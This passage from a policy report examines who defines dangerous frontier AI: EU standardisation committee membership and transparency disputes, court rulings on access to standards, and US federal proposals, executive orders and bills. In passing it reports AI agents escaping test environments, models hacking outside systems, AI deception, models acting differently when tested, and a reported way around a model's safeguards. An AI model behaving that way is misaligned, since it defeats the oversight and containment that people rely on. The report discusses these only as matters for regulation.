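Consumers, trade unions, small firms and environmental groups each have an EU-funded organisation that follows European standards. They can join the discussions but not vote. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafted EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act. The four organisations' grants total about €4.2 million a year, according to European Commission figures, and cover standards on every subject.

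### Counting the companies in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 (Euronews, 2025). Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55% of the total. Almost a quarter of that group came from US companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. Civil society made up 9% of the members.

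The group sorted members by employer, but the committee publishes no official list of employers that could be used to check the results. The 55% figure counts every consultant as a corporate representative. Without the consultants, companies had 38% of the members. A consultant may work for Google one month and a ministry the next, and does not have to name either client. The count also gives equal weight to an expert who writes half a draft and one who rarely attends.

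The European Commission accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was in the majority and put the number of registered experts at over 200. If so, the count of 143 may have missed more than a quarter of them.

A year later, the Commission cited a survey that suggested the opposite. The committee's own task group on inclusiveness had sent members a questionnaire in March 2025 and found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But the results are on a private platform, and the Commission did not say how many experts had answered.

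Both figures could be accurate. If as few as seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, the corporate majority in the first count would become a minority. A published list of employers and clients would settle most of the disagreement.

### The Ombudsman case

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that handles risk management. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose agendas and minutes should be in a public register, according to an earlier Ombudsman inquiry. It also wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

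In August the Commission responded to the request for documents, saying it held none that showed the experts' affiliations. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. The Commission's detailed reply, sent in February 2026, made three main arguments.

- Standardisation is a private activity that works by consensus. The Commission monitors it but has no power to rewrite the technical content.
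- The Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal, and can refuse. Parliament and member states can object afterwards.
- Drafts and minutes are not part of EU law. The Commission must refuse to release such documents if this would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires it.

The Commission actively supervises the drafting. It had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act's implementation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail. One of their criteria is that a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices". If the Commission applied this criterion strictly to a future standard on systemic risk, a text that let North and South each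 choose their own risk limit might fail.

Its third argument is a weaker answer to the complaint. An official can judge whether a draft fits the AI Act without knowing who wrote it, but a citizen who suspects that a company weakened a clause needs to know who proposed the change. On the committee's internal platform, the Commission could see only which national body had appointed each expert. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent.

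European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote to the Commission again on 30 April. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she welcomed the Commission's detailed reply but said that transparency remained an issue. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work before approving it, and was trying to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.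 The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request two days later.

An Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, so the experts' employers can remain confidential. But the Commission's request for the AI Act standards already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they involve different interests. A request for a standard on general-purpose models could also require them to publish how many experts come from each kind of employer.

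### The European rulings

Corporate Europe Observatory based its complaint on two judgments of the EU Court of Justice. The first case arose after a youth centre in Dublin cracked because the stone under its floors contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court to interpret a harmonised standard for such stone.

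In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, because such a standard is part of EU law. The ruling did not make the standard compulsory, and the Irish courts could still use other evidence to decide whether the stone in dispute met the contract. ECOS's *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018) argues that the European system had not changed enough to match the legal status of harmonised standards.

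The second case began when Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and Right to Know, an Irish non-profit, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024, ruling that an "overriding public interest" justified disclosure (Euronews, 2024). CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stressed that the standards bodies still owned the copyright.

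The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law. It cited EN 18286 in October 2026, so anyone in the EU should be able to get a free copy from the Commission. The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether the public may also see minutes or lists of participants, as Anjinho pointed out in her April letter.

### The American dispute over access

American standards bodies have had a similar dispute with Public.Resource.Org, which posted hundreds of standards named in federal rules or state laws. ASTM, which writes standards for materials and products, and two other bodies sued it for copyright infringement. They argued that they fund their work by selling copies of their standards and would write fewer if anyone could give copies away.

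In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that non-commercial posting of standards that had become law was fair use. The court did not cancel the copyrights or require the standards bodies to provide free copies. The Pro Codes Act would have protected standards bodies' copyright in standards named in law if they let the public read those standards online for free, but the bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House in 2024.

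Federal agencies must ensure that any standard they incorporate into regulations is "reasonably available" to the people it affects. For ISO 13485, the standard for medical device makers, ANSI offers a free version that people can read on screen. If a federal agency made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory, it would have to arrange something comparable.

The table compares how a member of the public could read and contest different texts.

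| Text | Reading it | Contesting it |
|---|---|---|
| A draft European standard, such as the one on risk management | Through a national standards body during the public enquiry | Send comments in the enquiry |
| A harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, such as EN 18286 | Ask the Commission for a copy | Ask Parliament or a government to object, or raise the issue in a national court |
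| ISO/IEC 42001, where no law incorporates it | Normally buy a copy | Send comments through a national body when ISO and the IEC revise it |
| A standard in a US federal rule, such as ISO 13485 | Free on screen, or from a non-profit that posts it | Comment on the proposed rule, or sue the agency |
| A statute, such as California's SB 53 | Free online | Lobby or vote for a change, or challenge the law in court |

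People can comment in a European enquiry even if they do not belong to their national standards body, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. Contesting a finished standard is harder. To sue directly in the EU courts, someone normally has to show that the Commission's decision to cite the standard affects them in particular. A job applicant rejected by an AI system could more easily sue the employer in a national court and argue that following the standard was not enough to satisfy the AI Act. The judge could then refer the question to the Court of Justice, which typically takes more than a year to answer.

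### Expertise and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Commission defends the companies' role in JTC 21 by arguing that the work requires technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. The argument is stronger for frontier models than for most products, because developers can test models for months before release, see how people misuse them, and know about failures they have not published. A committee without developers could easily write a test that does not work.

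People outside the developers also have relevant knowledge. Government institutes such as AISI test frontier models, and virologists know more than most AI engineers about why novices fail in a laboratory. Some questions, such as how much risk to accept and how to interpret fundamental rights, are not technical. In *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Christine Galvagna doubts that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC similarly wants to keep the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights out of standards (*For a standardisation governance act*, 2024).

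The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on a company's knowledge. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check, on its behalf, that a design meets the rules. Boeing had added software to the 737 MAX that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

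Aviation had a numerical limit of one failure per billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, but it applies only to failures that would be catastrophic. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of the software in normal flight as "major", a category with a limit 10,000 times looser. It assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

A 2020 investigation by a committee of the US House of Representatives found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

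The same thing could happen with a capability threshold. A legislature could set an exact limit for biological risk, and a developer under pressure to release a model could still choose an easy test or explain away a worrying result. The case is therefore strong evidence for outside checks on results and protection for employees who report problems.

The Boeing case is weaker evidence against letting companies help write standards, because Boeing's employees were judging their own company's product, while members of a standards committee write general rules alongside competitors, academics and officials. But competitors can still share an interest in a loose limit. After the crashes, Congress kept the FAA's system of delegation but gave the agency more control over who could act for it, and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with those people's work.

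### Whether legislatures do better

The same companies also lobby legislatures. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a Transparency International EU study, examines a 2025 proposal to weaken EU laws on corporate sustainability. It finds that the Commission relied on limited consultation behind closed doors, in which large companies and those with links to US interests were over-represented. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) describes a campaign by large technology companies, with support from Germany and Ireland, to weaken data protection.

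Anjinho has been harsher about how the Commission prepares legislation than about how it supervises AI standards. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman points to procedural shortcomings in Commission's drafting* reports that in November 2025 she found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three urgent proposals, including one on sustainability. The Commission had skipped some of its own rules on impact assessments and public consultation.

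Legislatures are still easier to scrutinize in two ways. Kergueno and her co-authors could study the lobbying partly because key legislators' meeting records were available, but nobody outside JTC 21 can study lobbying in its working groups like this. The public can also compare versions of a bill, such as the July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 and the enacted law.

A legislature can also pass a rule over companies' objections. A standards committee has to seek consensus, which gives well-organised objectors a strong position. The need for consensus protects small countries and consumer groups as well as developers, but developers can afford to object for longer.

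### The faster European procedure

The same concerns apply to the October 2025 shortcut that lets late AI Act standards skip the final vote. Commission officials supported it at a JTC 21 meeting that November, where they blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. They also promised to check each requested standard before its public enquiry. Defenders can add that the public can still comment, and that late standards leave companies to interpret the law by themselves.

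Critics can answer that the final vote is the last chance for national bodies to reject a draft after seeing how the experts handled their comments. Skipping it also gives more influence to the small groups that finish the delayed drafts. This matters most where experts disagree, and in December 2025 the working group on risk management was still dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft. Skipping the vote would probably harm legitimacy less for a text on record-keeping than for one on how much risk is acceptable.

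DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, wants faster procedures but no major change to the law. Its *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) argues that the legal framework works and that the problems lie in how officials and standards bodies apply it. In October 2026 the Commission nonetheless proposed changing the framework to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines, make it easier for small firms to take part, and let other organisations that develop standards contribute. An industry consortium such as MLCommons might then be able to supply a test for frontier models, and the Commission would have to decide how much to ask about who wrote the test.

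## Proposals for a US federal regime and the place of standards in them

The US federal government has also not settled who should write the tests, and Congress has passed no law that defines a dangerous frontier model. President Trump has made voluntary arrangements with developers, while members of both parties have drafted bills that would impose duties instead. None of the main proposals appears to take its definition of danger from an existing standard. They differ over whether an intelligence agency, the Commerce Department, Congress or the companies should define danger.

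### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration created the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023 to test frontier models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The center's main work hardly changed, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out, and it still evaluates models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks.

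Lutnick's department also told the center to write voluntary guidelines, help industry develop standards, assess foreign models and focus on "demonstrable risks". The instructions set no capability threshold, and CAISI depends on voluntary agreements to test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed agreements in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, by which time the center had renegotiated the older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). If CAISI found that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company and the White House would probably take notice, but CAISI could not delay the release.

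The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would write CAISI into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary would appoint its director. CAISI would develop voluntary guidelines and standards on topics such as tampering with models and resistance to attack, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not protect its director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days.

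### Executive Order 14409 and its classified threshold

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult officials including the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. NIST's director has a consulting role in the wider programme, but the order does not name them among the officials for this decision.

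The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it, though CAISI could still test that model under a separate agreement.

A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered and then offer early access. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House discussed the details with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but did not plan to publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes complaints from smaller labs. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but they could publish the level of ability at which a model is covered. Until they do, outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats two similar models alike.

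The order explicitly gives no authority for mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two models. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), someone had reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that could expose their hacking abilities. The department told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not quickly block only foreign nationals. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June.

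The government acted on a suspected danger and reversed course within 18 days, without defining a dangerous model. No standards body or legislature could have moved that fast. But other developers could not learn from the episode how weak their own safeguards would have to be before they received the same letter.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, Trump published an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It is known both as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

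- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

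None of these layers includes a capability threshold. If South, the hypothetical developer with the looser limit on biological risk, signed the agreement, the auditor would check whether South's controls worked as intended. South could pass without tightening its limit.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. What they write will be a standard in the ISO/IEC sense only if a recognised body approves it. They could submit it to INCITS, which is already working on a frontier AI standard, but they would have to persuade other members.

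Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a signatory that misrepresented its safety controls. But Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

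### Who would define danger under the bills in Congress

The bills differ in how much Congress would settle itself and how much it would leave to an agency.

| Proposal | Who would identify the danger | Main effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate, 2025) | Congress sets a computing threshold, and federal testers look for dangers above it | No deployment without taking part in federal testing |
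| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | Congress defines catastrophic risk, and CAISI writes voluntary standards | Federal rules, with state AI laws preempted for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (House, July 2026) | Congress defines incidents, and a Commerce official sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Compliance with those requirements, and incident reports |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | The commerce secretary could ask for proof of reasonable steps | A duty of care, and a federal power to block unsafe models |
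| American AI Security Act (House, September 2026) | The NSA, through its own tests | Full NSA access before release |

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. Mills reports that the NSA would test whether powerful models could be used in cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would therefore make the early access in Trump's order compulsory and extend it beyond cyber risks. The NSA is a sensible choice for testing hacking ability, but it would need help from biologists to judge whether a model's laboratory advice works. Congress would also have to decide what happens after a bad result, since access to a model does not by itself give the government power to stop its release.

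Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing a year earlier. Their bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the fine for non-compliance as at least $1 million a day. A company that released a model 100 days before complying would owe at least $100 million, 100 times California's maximum for a single violation. One aim in the U.S. Senate text is to base regulatory decisions on "empirical testing", so Congress would collect results first and could define dangerous capabilities later. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been exempt because they took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

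The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would close the gap in California's law that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. Its definition of a critical safety incident, as summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), includes loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, and unauthorised access to a model's weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong analysis by a self-described non-lawyer, concludes that a developer would have 72 hours to report any model that broke out of its test environment. If agents at one company escaped twice a week, that company would file about 100 reports a year, many of them minor. An office with a few specialists could handle that, and the reports would show which companies repeatedly fail to contain their models.

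The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines "AI-related development expenditures", which include spending on training, security and evaluation. A coverage test based on spending could reach a company that trains very large models before it earns much, which California's revenue test does not do well.

The bill would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. INCITS is unlikely to finish a standard in that time. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 generally requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so is impractical or conflicts with other law. The under secretary could therefore take requirements for audits and record-keeping from ISO/IEC 42001 but would have to look elsewhere for capability thresholds. The companies' own frameworks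 are the most obvious source. Unless the office had enough experts of its own, the government could end up issuing the industry's thresholds as federal rules.

Standards would have a different role under the Senate draft. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the draft would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer would naturally cite the standards it follows as proof. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws.

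American courts have long accepted industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. If judges treated a duty of care for AI the same way, South could not defend its loose limit just by showing that other developers had similar ones.

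Another Senate measure would require only that certain AI companies disclose more, and the FTC would enforce it (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

Congress has made little progress on any of this. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Johnson also said that technical advances had made an earlier House AI task force's recommendations obsolete.

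### What the developers propose

Developers themselves now ask for some regulation. By July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for it. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States but disagreed about the federal government's role.

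Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The waiting period would need an agreed measure of "much stronger". Suppose the law used pretraining loss, which at OpenAI has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year. If each fall of 0.05 triggered a 75-day wait, a company improving at that pace would wait about three times a year, or about 225 days in total. A trigger of 0.15 would mean roughly one wait a year. A standards body could agree on how to measure loss, but choosing the trigger is a political decision, because it would determine how much the policy slows AI research.

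### Disclosure, binding standards or self-regulation

*Trust but Verify* and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* both favour starting with disclosure, so that legislators do not set detailed rules too early.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, thinks voluntary transparency has already shown its limits. In September it wrote to Senate leaders with organisations such as Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen. They want binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and mandatory independent audits. They argue that companies have released products that endanger users and have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

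Recent events support part of their argument. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Publishing a safety framework would not necessarily have revealed those warnings. But the letter does not say where an agency should set its limits, and an agency would face the same uncertain test results as the companies.

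Supporters of self-regulation doubt that officials can judge such complicated systems. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into these models, and his June order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" as a threat to innovation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the September agreement "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Companies can revise voluntary commitments as easily when keeping them becomes expensive as when a test stops working.

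The signatories and the White House disagree about what comes next. Amodei called the agreement "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. When Amodei published his November plan, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, a December report by Axios. The term means that an industry gets the government to regulate in its favour, for example through rules that small rivals cannot afford. A $5 million evaluation would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 10% at a company with $50 million.

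This is a good reason to exempt small developers or pay for their tests, but it is a weaker objection to a plan aimed at frontier labs, since Anthropic would bear the costs too. Large companies also have much influence under the voluntary approach Sacks prefers. They discussed the classified testing programme with officials in August, and six of them will now write best practices together. Sacks and Americans for Responsible Innovation both worry about companies writing their own rules, but disagree about whether legislation would make this more or less likely.

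### Hazard levels modelled on nuclear material and pathogens

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper, proposes that the government define hazard levels for AI, modelled on the categories for nuclear material and pathogens. If each level came with compulsory safeguards, North and South could no longer choose their own boundaries. The idea has a precedent in company policy. METR noted in 2024 that Anthropic had based its AI safety levels loosely on US biosafety levels.

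Nuclear material is much easier to classify than a model. US rules require the strictest protection for 5,000 grams or more of weapons-usable material, calculated as

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium).

Uranium-235 counts only if it is in uranium enriched to at least 20%. If a site has 3,000 grams of it and 1,000 grams of plutonium, the plutonium counts as 2,500 grams, so the total is 5,500 grams. That is over the limit, and would be even if the measurement were wrong by 1%. Two inspectors with good instruments should agree, and the material, unlike an AI model, will not become more dangerous when someone publishes a better prompt.

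Testers can't measure a model's danger nearly so well. Suppose the third of four hazard levels began where a model doubled a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, and testers estimated that a model multiplied that chance by between 1.5 and four. The model could belong on either side of the boundary. Its result could also change after release if users gave it new tools, trained it further or removed its safeguards. Unlike plutonium, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a thief can copy it while leaving the original in place.

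Pathogens are a closer comparison because classifying them requires judgement. Biosafety experts consider how easily an organism infects people, how it spreads, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. The precautions also depend on the work. A laboratory can handle clinical samples containing HIV at biosafety level 2 but needs level 3 to grow large volumes of the virus. Modifying a pathogen can make its usual classification misleading, as scientists showed in 2011 when they altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets.

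Biosafety practice suggests some ways to assign safety levels to models whose risks are hard to measure. In early 2020, when little was known about the COVID-19 virus, US guidance called for biosafety level 3 precautions when growing it. A regulator could similarly place a model in the higher of two possible levels until it had better evidence, as OpenAI has sometimes done with its own models. The regulator could also base the level on both the model and its use, so that a model would need stricter controls when running a laboratory's robots than when answering customers' questions. Testers would reassess a model after major changes to its tools or training.

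These answers have drawbacks. If testers can rarely rule out a dangerous ability, most frontier models will end up at the higher level, and the scale will no longer distinguish between them. Biosafety levels also mainly protect laboratory staff and the surrounding community from accidents, while the safeguards on a public model must withstand people who want to cause harm.

Governments can learn from these fields without measuring AI risk as precisely as plutonium. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups frontier AI with civil nuclear power, aviation and dangerous life sciences research as "security-critical" because of the extreme risks these sectors pose to national security. It proposes mandatory incident reporting, which does not require placing each model on a scale. Hazard levels would go further. Their main benefit would be consistency,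 since every developer would face the same boundaries, but the government would need a way to deal with models close to a boundary.

### What federal preemption would do to the state definitions

Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when the two conflict or when Congress expressly bars states from regulating a subject. A president can't preempt a state statute simply by announcing a policy. In December 2025 Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold funding from some states, according to Mills. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as Pillsbury (2026) reports. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the June order doesn't address preemption of state laws. California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the nearly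 identical ones in New York and Illinois, therefore remain in place unless Congress or a court acts.

The effect of preempting state laws would depend on what Congress replaced them with. The table uses a hypothetical incident similar to the Hugging Face break-in as the test case.

| Federal approach | State definitions | Would the developer have to report the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A federal minimum based on the FRONTIER Act's definitions, to which states can add | Remain enforceable | Yes, under federal law |
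| The FRONTIER Act's definitions, with state laws preempted | No longer enforceable | Yes, under federal law |
| The state definitions copied into federal law, with state laws preempted | Survive only as federal law | Probably not |
| Voluntary federal standards, with state laws preempted | No longer enforceable | No |

OpenAI's June blueprint is closest to the third approach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants to write recent state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and preempt the states. Developers would have one set of duties nationwide, but Congress could also copy the gaps in the definitions, and California could no longer fix them through its yearly review or a new bill.

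The Great American AI Act would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). DLA Piper thinks the bill's wording could displace all three frontier laws. If preemption began in January 2027 and covered them, the Illinois duties to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits, which are due in January 2028, could not take effect until January 2030. California's attorney general would also lose the power to penalise a company for breaking the promises in its published framework. Unless the federal replacement included a similar power, keeping those promises would become voluntary again.

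In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan argue for a single, clear national framework. There is a strong case for one federal definition, because a developer's models cross state lines and a catastrophe would too. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal minimum that leaves states free to add rules, because Congress might otherwise replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of the three state laws said that protecting the public was urgent and called recent hacking and deception by AI agents a "warning shot".

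The same definition does not have to apply to every duty. Congress could preempt state definitions for incident reports, so that companies file one report to one office, and still let states require audits or protect whistleblowers. If it adopted a federal capability threshold, it could let states keep their own until the federal one took effect, so that there would be no gap between them.
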